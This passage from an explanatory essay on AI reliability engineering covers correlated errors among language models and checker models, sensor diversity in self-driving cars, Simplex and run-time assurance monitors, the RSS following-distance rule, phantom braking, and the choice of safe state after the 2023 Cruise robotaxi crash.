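AI has made diverse versions easy to produce, so researchers have begun to repeat these experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents built on 23 models. The agents made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million further cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle passing through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

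Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. This is a real benefit, but one very poor program produced more than half of the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that 44% fell to below 30%.

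Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer to a question. Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

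People share mistakes too, but possibly fewer than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is approximate.

A pool of models may also share errors that comparing them in pairs does not reveal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. That share was about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model. Newer models will probably fail together on fewer problems,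 but a lower error rate does not make the remaining errors independent.

### Using one model to check another

If a second model checks the first, errors get through when both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models judging the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

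p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model and its checker each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. The researchers found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, which raises that share to 4.2%. Choosing a checker from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 3.3%. Staying within the same family but choosing a checker that accepts only 5% of false claims lowers the share to 2.9%. In this example, a more accurate checker helps more than one from another family.

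The measured benefit of switching model families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from their internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the other, pairs from different families did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Mixing models did help in Nogueira and colleagues' coding tests, so a different family is worth trying, but a team should measure the effect on its own task.

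Adding more checkers brings little extra protection when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, was neutral towards it or contradicted it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a standard formula the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

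A team can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test misses the mistake.

A better check gives the second model evidence the first did not have, or uses something other than a model. If an agent writes billing software, running its code on last year's invoices will probably reveal more than asking another model whether the code looks right. A program that enforces fixed rules also avoids errors that come from shared training, though its rules can still be wrong.

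### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

The best-known dispute about diversity in AI products is over which sensors a self-driving car should use. Tesla relies on cameras and began dropping radar from its cars in 2021. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with lidar and radar.

Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive mainly by sight, on roads with signs, signals and markings made for eyes. They argue that the hard part is understanding the scene, and that another sensor doesn't solve that. The Tempe crash gives this argument some support, because radar and lidar detected the woman more than five seconds before impact and the software still failed to predict her path. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which can then supply training data.

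Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says that extra sensors can make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict. If it acts on a false radar return from a bridge, for example, the car may brake needlessly with a lorry behind it. More hardware can also cause new faults. Uber and Volvo switched off a car's built-in emergency braking partly because their radars could interfere with each other.

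A car benefits from several types of sensor because its cameras share weaknesses, however many it has. The National Academies point out that images become ambiguous at a distance and in poor light, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust. Low sun can dazzle every camera that faces it. Lidar provides its own light and measures distance directly, while radar measures speed and works better in fog. Heavy rain or snow can impair both lidar and cameras, so the sensor types are not fully independent, but they rarely fail for all the same reasons.

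Neither side has decisive evidence from the road. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. People also crash in those conditions, and we can't tell from these crashes whether lidar would have prevented them. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but they also use detailed maps and drive only in chosen areas, so the sensors may not be the main reason.

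When sensors conflict, a fixed rule about which one to trust is a poor solution. Suppose a person is in the car's path in 1,000 of every million moments. The lidar detects 99% of these people and reports a person who isn't there in 0.1% of the other moments. The camera misses 1% of people in clear weather and 50% in fog, and its false alarms are rare enough to ignore. How likely is it that someone is in the car's path when the lidar reports a person and the camera doesn't?

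- In clear weather, about 10 of these conflicts involve a real person and about 1,000 are false alarms, so the chance that someone is there is about 1%.
- In fog, about 495 involve a real person and the false alarms stay at about 1,000, so the chance is about 33%.

The same conflict therefore calls for braking in fog, but in clear weather it may be enough to ease off the accelerator while the sensors take new readings. This is close to the National Academies' advice to slow down when the system can't identify an object ahead. Removing the lidar would remove the conflict, but in fog the car would then have no warning of half the people in its path.

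The case for several types of sensor is stronger for a car with no human driver to take over, provided that the software handles conflicts between the sensors well. A company whose cars carry cameras, lidar and radar could test this by replaying recorded drives without the lidar and radar data, then counting how many people the software misses and how many needless stops it avoids.

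## Monitors that overrule the AI

A monitor checks what the AI proposes to do and blocks or replaces any action that fails the check. This is an easier job than the AI's, whereas a backup braking unit does the same job as the part it backs up. Engineers can often prove that a small checking program works correctly, even when they can't prove this for the AI.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

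*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the example of sorting a list. A team has two sorting programs, one slow but simple enough to prove correct, the other fast but too complicated to verify. The team can still use the fast program if a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks the order of the result in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead. The final list is therefore always correct, and Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the sorting.

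There is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Sha's monitor checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that might take the system beyond the point where a simple controller could keep it stable, and allows all others, even poor ones. The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha's rule is that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

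A monitor that overrules the AI uses redundancy differently from a system that votes among several versions. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as summarised by Foo under the same title, argues that diversity can raise or lower reliability depending on the architecture. On this view, a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters more. The core still has to be independent enough of the AI that one fault does not disable both.

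A product can use such a monitor only if simple software can recognise danger and a simple action can avoid it. A voice assistant can avoid danger by declining to answer, but it cannot use this kind of monitor because no short program can reliably tell a dangerous challenge from a harmless one.

### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

Sha's arrangement for control systems is called the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller, which may be an AI model, a simple safety controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a control cycle that works roughly as follows:

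1. Sensors take measurements, and the software updates its estimate of the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. Both controllers use this estimate to calculate a command.
3. The decision module predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to.
4. If the safety controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the decision module passes on the advanced controller's command. Otherwise, it passes on the safety controller's command.
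5. The motors or brakes carry out the command, and the software records it for use in the next estimate.

One of Crenshaw's examples is a small car that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall and whose position is measured to within 0.25 metres. Suppose it is heading straight for the wall at 3 m/s and the AI keeps proposing to hold that speed. The safety controller can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 3² ÷ (2 × 6) = 0.75 metres to stop the car. It must therefore take over while the measured distance is at least 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.5 metres.

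| Measured distance to the wall | Distance after one more cycle at 3 m/s | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 m | 1.8 m | Allow the AI's command |
| 1.8 m | 1.5 m | Allow the AI's command |
| 1.5 m | 1.2 m | Reject it and brake |

The car stops at a measured distance of 0.75 metres from the wall and a true distance of at least 0.5 metres. If the decision module had waited until the measured distance was 0.5 metres, the car would have hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s, even with an exact measurement and a perfect safety controller. The decision module therefore has to switch to the safety controller while recovery is still possible, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

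The designer also has to decide when to return control to the AI. If this happens as soon as the car is more than 1.5 metres from the wall, the AI may drive towards the wall again, and the two controllers could alternate many times a second. A simple remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the safety controller takes over at 1.5 metres but returns control only beyond, say, 2.5 metres. Some designs avoid the alternation by never returning control, but then the user loses the AI's better performance for the rest of the trip, even if the problem was momentary.

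A Simplex system also depends on its sensors. Crenshaw notes that one early prototype, which balanced an upright pendulum on a moving cart, could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor. Crenshaw also applied Simplex to the vision system that located small cars in a laboratory where they had been colliding. The new version reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and also reported its confidence, so a car could stop when its position was uncertain.

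### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation calls this arrangement run-time assurance and has a standard for it, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Makers of aircraft software normally have to show before flight that each function works as intended. The standard offers an alternative for functions too complex to verify this way, including some based on machine learning. It was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind but may also apply to crewed ones.

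Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a safety monitor that watches the complex function or the aircraft as a whole, and a switch that hands control to a recovery function if either misbehaves. These simpler parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job requires. If a steering mistake could destroy the aircraft, for example, the monitor needs the most demanding level, but the AI that steers does not. The manufacturer can then update the AI with few changes to the original approval.

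The standard also limits the AI to situations where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone's only recovery function is to climb straight up. That would work over an open field but not under a bridge, so the drone would have to stay away from bridges, however well the AI flies.

One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot. Another comes from a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones. The monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over a town.

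### A formula for following distance

A monitor for a self-driving car needs a precise rule for when a situation becomes dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that software can check than about how to drive.

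The simplest rule is to avoid hitting the car in front. It assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2B)

- d is the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead. If the result is negative, d is zero.
- v₁ is the speed of the following car.
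- v₂ is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ (rho) is the response time of the following car, before it starts to brake.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most that the car ahead might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

- During its response time, the following car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
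- It then needs 21.5² ÷ (2 × 4) = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The car ahead stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
- The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

This is slightly more than the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep, which is 40 metres at this speed. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
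| None | 43 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 m |
| Following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| Car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 35 m |
| Car ahead could stop instantly | 68 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the following car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. With several vehicles nearby, the software calculates a limit for each one and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which follows this rule will never rear-end the car ahead if the assumptions hold.

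These assumptions do not always hold. A car that runs into a stationary lorry decelerates at far more than 8 m/s², and the car behind may then need close to 68 metres. If every car kept that distance instead of 43 metres, a lane at 20 m/s would carry fewer than 1,000 cars an hour instead of about 1,500, allowing 5 metres for the length of each car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others. That seems right, since a company choosing its own values could make its cars look compliant by assuming gentler braking ahead.

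### When perception gives the rule wrong numbers

The formula can only use the distances and speeds that the car's perception software supplies. If the software reports that the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s when its real speed is 15 m/s, the monitor accepts a gap of 43 metres when the safe gap is 54. If the software fails to detect the car ahead, the monitor has no gap to check.

RSS also has rules for pedestrians, but they might not have prevented the Tempe crash if they had used the same perception data. Uber's system treated the woman as a static object or as traffic in the next lane, and a monitor relying on that data would probably not have braked.

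Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem. They propose testing it on large sets of recorded data and having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. The proof covers only the car's decisions, so the safety of the whole car also depends on how independent those subsystems really are.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor assesses whether the AI's output is trustworthy. It can check whether the input resembles the training data, whether the model has high confidence in its answer, or whether the answer is stable.

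A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually compares the model's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones. The National Academies recommend that every machine-learned component have its own detector, but explain that none will be perfect because a model learns only the features it needs for its training task. A network trained to tell cars from lorries, for example, may learn nothing about loads that stick out behind. It could then represent a car carrying a long ladder just like any other car, and the detector would find nothing unusual.

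A detector's threshold may also stop working when conditions change. Suppose a detector's scores for familiar images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team sets the alarm at 1.64, which wrongly flags 5% of familiar images. Scores for unfamiliar objects average 3 with the same spread, so the detector catches 91% of them. If rain then raises the scores of familiar images by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. Raising the threshold by 1 brings the rate back to 5%, but in dry weather the detector would then catch only 64% of unfamiliar objects.

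The National Academies concluded in 2025 that developers cannot fully check the error rate of a detector for unfamiliar objects before release. Any estimate depends on the unfamiliar objects in the test being representative of those the product will meet later, which nobody can confirm in advance. Detectors that recognise when a car has left the conditions it was designed for are easier to test, because engineers can collect examples of fog or darkness. But if such a detector relies on machine-learned vision, it can also make mistakes in those conditions.

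Uncertainty estimates need to be calibrated. If a model reports 99% confidence that a pedestrian will go to one of three places, about 10 of every 1,000 such predictions should be wrong. If 50 are wrong on wet evenings, a monitor that accepts any prediction with at least 99% confidence is letting through five times as many errors as its designers intended. A team should therefore measure calibration separately for each condition, because combined results can look good even when calibration is poor in rain.

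A monitor can also test stability by altering the input slightly, for instance by blurring an image, and checking whether the answer changes. *Safety* warns that methods that verify this rigorously can require as much computation as running the model several thousand times. At 20 milliseconds a run, 3,000 runs take a minute, which is too slow for a moving car. A monitor can instead compare each answer with the previous ones, which takes almost no computation. In Tempe, even a crude check for changing labels could have triggered the car to slow down.

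The National Academies suggest that, besides slowing down, the car turn up its headlights at night and leave a very wide margin around an unfamiliar object that looks able to move. However, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the AI is right, so the car still needs a rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that can apply the brakes will sometimes brake when it doesn't need to. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. A million checks take 100,000 seconds, so the car would brake hard for a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day, this would happen about 360 times a day.

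Suppose a monitor checks for danger ten times a second and is right 999,999 times in a million. If the car needs it once in 5,000 hours, it will brake needlessly about 180 times for each time it brakes for a real danger, so almost every time a passenger notices the monitor, it will be wrong.

### Phantom braking and what emergency braking prevents

Drivers call needless braking "phantom braking". The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The investigation covered 695,000 cars when the agency closed it in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents, most of them reported by Tesla, with no crashes or injuries.

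The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022, and Sina Finance's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2* (2026) reports that complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure. The update may well have helped, but owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had got used to.

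Needless braking can cause harm. Carscoops reports that NHTSA received 44 complaints about automatic emergency braking in the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, including reports of one crash and four injuries, and upgraded its investigation. Complaint counts don't give the true rate of crashes per needless braking, because drivers are more likely to report an event that ends in a crash than one that ends safely.

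The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, has found in crash records that cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. Cars whose systems also detect pedestrians had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but the institute found no clear benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

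A rough calculation can compare the crashes that emergency braking prevents with those that needless braking causes. Suppose a million cars would otherwise run into the vehicle ahead 10,000 times a year, and emergency braking prevents half of these crashes. If each car brakes needlessly once a year, one in 200 of those events would have to cause a crash to offset the 5,000 prevented. If each car brakes needlessly every 28 hours and drives 400 hours a year, the break-even point is about one in 2,900. The Tesla figures suggest that the real risk can be lower than either, since no crashes in 25,900 incidents is consistent with a rate of at most about one in 8,600. But those incidents probably included much gentle braking, and a driver who finds the system alarming may switch it off and lose the benefit.

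### Ways to reduce false alarms

The monitor can wait for confirmation before braking, brake gently at first, or require a second sensor to agree. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and has an obstacle 25 metres ahead, which is its stopping distance. Suppose also that a false alarm has a 50% chance of lasting from one check to the next, so one in 32 lasts for five more checks, or half a second.

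| Response to an alarm | Result if the obstacle is real | Result of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at once | Stops just in time | A hard stop every 28 hours |
| Wait half a second, then brake hard | Hits it at 12.6 m/s (28 mph) | A hard stop every 890 hours |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for half a second, then hard | Hits it at 9.8 m/s (22 mph) | Loses 1.5 m/s every 28 hours, with a hard stop every 890 hours |
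| Brake hard only if a second sensor agrees | Stops in time if both detect it, otherwise hits it at 20 m/s | A hard stop only when both are wrong together |

Waiting filters out brief false alarms but not lasting ones, such as a misread road sign that stays in view until the car reaches it. It also uses up stopping distance when the car has none to spare, as Uber's one-second hold did. Braking gently during the wait recovers some of that distance, and a false alarm then slows the car by only about 3 mph, which a driver behind can usually handle. Passengers may still find the braking irritating if it happens every 28 hours.

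Requiring both sensors to agree adds no delay, but the car then misses every obstacle that either sensor misses, which is a serious problem in fog. The monitor could instead brake gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard only when both do. An exception could allow hard braking on one sensor's detection when the other is known to be working badly.

The response time in the RSS formula should also include any planned wait. Adding half a second to the earlier example raises the safe gap from 43 to 63 metres. A car needs the longer gap to have time to confirm an alarm about the car ahead, because at the shorter gap it has to brake straight away. When a person steps out from behind a parked van, there may be no spare distance. The best compromise is then to start braking gently at the first alarm and wait for confirmation only while the car can still stop in time.

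## Choosing the safe state

A monitor can block a dangerous action, but the product must then do something else. A train can usually stop, and a voice assistant can decline to answer. A car has no single response that is safe everywhere, so its designers have to choose a response for each failure and setting.

### Who each option endangers

A product that cannot operate normally can stop, continue with reduced ability, move somewhere safer or hand over to a person. Designers should ask whom each option would endanger, because the answer often changes with the surroundings.

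Stopping a car in a traffic lane may be a nuisance in a city but fatal on a motorway, where drivers behind need more distance to stop. Suppose the driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 11 m/s (25 mph), that driver needs about 31 metres to stop. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the distance is about 124 metres, and one more second of inattention adds another 30.

Kröger and Brettin (2026) discuss these choices for private cars in *Automated vehicles*. They want a car that has stopped in a motorway lane to move out of it quickly if it can, and they regard the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop. But moving is also dangerous, because a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, a remote operator could lose the connection halfway, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to pull away.

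The right safe state also depends on why the car stopped. A car that stopped for heavy rain can wait for it to pass, but waiting will not fix failing steering. Even a good stopping place may become dangerous as traffic changes, so someone still has to decide what happens next.

### The minimal risk condition

Carmakers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may reach it by stopping in its current path, moving out of traffic or returning to its depot.

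Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" as defined in J3016 does not require the lowest possible risk. Koopman (2024) makes this point in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and adds that J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) define a safe state more strictly in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), they distinguish a safe state from a minimal risk condition because a minimal risk condition may carry more risk than is acceptable.

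The loose definition also makes it easy to excuse a poor design, because a car that could only ever stop in its lane would always meet its target. In a post for Stanford CIS (2022), the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes the condition a car can reach from the one it should reach. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best any driver could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the software can do, even though the car itself could still have reached the shoulder. Smith counts the second case as a failure of the automated driving system.

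Regulators have left much of this open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. Its drafts use the weaker term "mitigated risk condition". Under the requirements, according to the site's summary of draft guidance, a vehicle must reach this condition at specified times, but how and where it should stop are not specified. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a note on the draft, adds that manufacturers would not have to report a stop that ended in an unsafe place. A company that wants to know whether its fallback works should therefore record where each car stopped as well as whether it stopped.

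### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no one on board to take over. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, and a woman began to cross there against the pedestrian signal.

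Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Cruise filed the results with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024), and Koopman combined them into a timeline. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
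|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman entered the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She left the robotaxi's lane, heading into the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane while the car was still 21.5 feet from where it would hit her |
| −0.3 | | The software identified her as a pedestrian for the last time |
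| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hit her |
| 0.23 | | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | | It moved off to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | Wheel slip triggered a different fallback |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path.

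Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had started braking by the time she landed in its lane, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the robotaxi had been accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk, contrary to California's road rules, and should have treated a collision in the next lane as a warning. The first impact was probably harder to avoid than the dragging, but it was not clearly inevitable, because a car that had slowed when she stopped among the traffic would have had more time.

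The decision to move again depended on several errors:

- To work out which side of the car the impact was on, the software used the positions of the objects it had been tracking. It had lost consistent track of the woman, who was on the ground close to the bumper. The car's own body hid her from the relevant lidar sensors, apart from one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact.
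- After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. A side impact led to a milder response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept the place as suitable for stopping.
- The left camera showed the woman's legs throughout the manoeuvre. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them.

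Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, counting only parts that did not work as their designers intended. Losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the choice of response, because Cruise's collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The choice depended on her location, which the software had wrong. Cruise's summary describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause.

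The dragging ended because the woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made a wheel slip and produced inconsistent wheel speeds. The software responded as it would to a loss of driving ability, still without detecting that someone was under the car. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might otherwise have travelled 100 feet. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If it had waited even ten seconds, one of them might have seen what had happened and kept it still.

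Cruise paid for both reports. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The findings that damage Cruise, such as the visible legs and the misidentified side of impact, are therefore more convincing than Exponent's favourable comparison of the car with human drivers.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said a car with the new software would have stayed still in the same situation. By the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating.

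### Why pulling over looked reasonable

Before the crash, San Francisco's main complaint about robotaxis was that they stopped too readily. They had blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and in August 2023 a long line of Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He offers this as a plausible explanation, since the reports do not show how the engineers made the decision.

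The European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles state that, after an accident, the system should aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition. They define the manoeuvre for reaching that condition as slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. An engineer could easily read this as an instruction to pull over, which is also what a careful driver does when another car scrapes the side of theirs.

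The design was flawed because the car relied on a single estimate of where the impact had been, without checking what would happen if that estimate was wrong. A car that stays put after a real side impact blocks a lane for a short time, but one that moves after mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact can drag a person along the road.

### Staying put after a collision

Koopman proposes that, after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified, even if the car blocks traffic. The software would not have needed to recognise a body under the car to apply this rule here, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away and could no longer locate her.

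A simple version of the check would compare the people near the car just before the impact with those it can still locate afterwards, and keep the car still if anyone is missing. People constantly disappear behind parked vans on a crowded street, so the check would be a nuisance during normal driving, but it would be much less disruptive if it ran only after a collision. In the Cruise data that NHTSA analysed, 1,113 reports involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one.

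The rule is harder to defend on a fast road. Suppose that moving with a person trapped would do as much harm as a second crash. Suppose also that waiting one minute in a traffic lane leads to a second crash one time in 10,000 on a city street and one time in 50 on a motorway. The safer choice then depends on how likely it is that someone is trapped:

| What the car has detected | Chance that someone is trapped | City street | Motorway |
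|---|---|---|---|
| It hit something small that it can no longer see | 1 in 10 | Stay | Stay |
| An impact of unknown cause | 1 in 1,000 | Stay | Move |
| A lorry scraped its side and the cameras show nobody on foot | 1 in 100,000 | Move | Move |

The numbers are invented, but they show that "always stay" and "always clear the road" can both be wrong. They also show the value of a quick answer from remote staff. If the wait on the motorway is ten seconds instead of a minute, the chance of a second crash falls to about one in 300, so waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is trapped is higher than that. How quickly staff can answer depends on how many cars need help at once.

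In a fire, the people inside a car need to get out, but the car usually does not need to move. European Union rules require automatic doors to unlock in an emergency when it is safe, and require that passengers have a way out of a stationary vehicle. AustriaTech's *Procedure after a critical situation with an automated vehicle* (2025), which covers road tests in Austria, similarly requires staff to secure a test vehicle that cannot reach a safe condition and to get its occupants to safety.

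If someone is trapped under a burning car, staying still and moving may both be unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge this dilemma for remote operators. People at the scene can see more than the car can, so the car should move only on their advice. In San Francisco, emergency crews used the robotaxi's connection to ask Cruise's staff to keep it still while they freed the woman.

### Losing ability in steps

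Not every failure calls for an immediate stop. Graceful degradation means that a product gives up functions in steps as its condition worsens, keeping the most important ones for longest. Cruise's cars had five degraded states:

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault with no effect on driving | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
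| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car sensibly attempts simpler manoeuvres as it loses capabilities, but it enters a degraded state only when it detects a failure. After the collision, the robotaxi had too little information about its surroundings to pull over safely, but no component had reported a failure, so it attempted a demanding manoeuvre until wheel slip put it into a degraded state, apparently the fourth. A better scheme would also have the car attempt less when its information is poor, such as after any impact whose cause it cannot identify.

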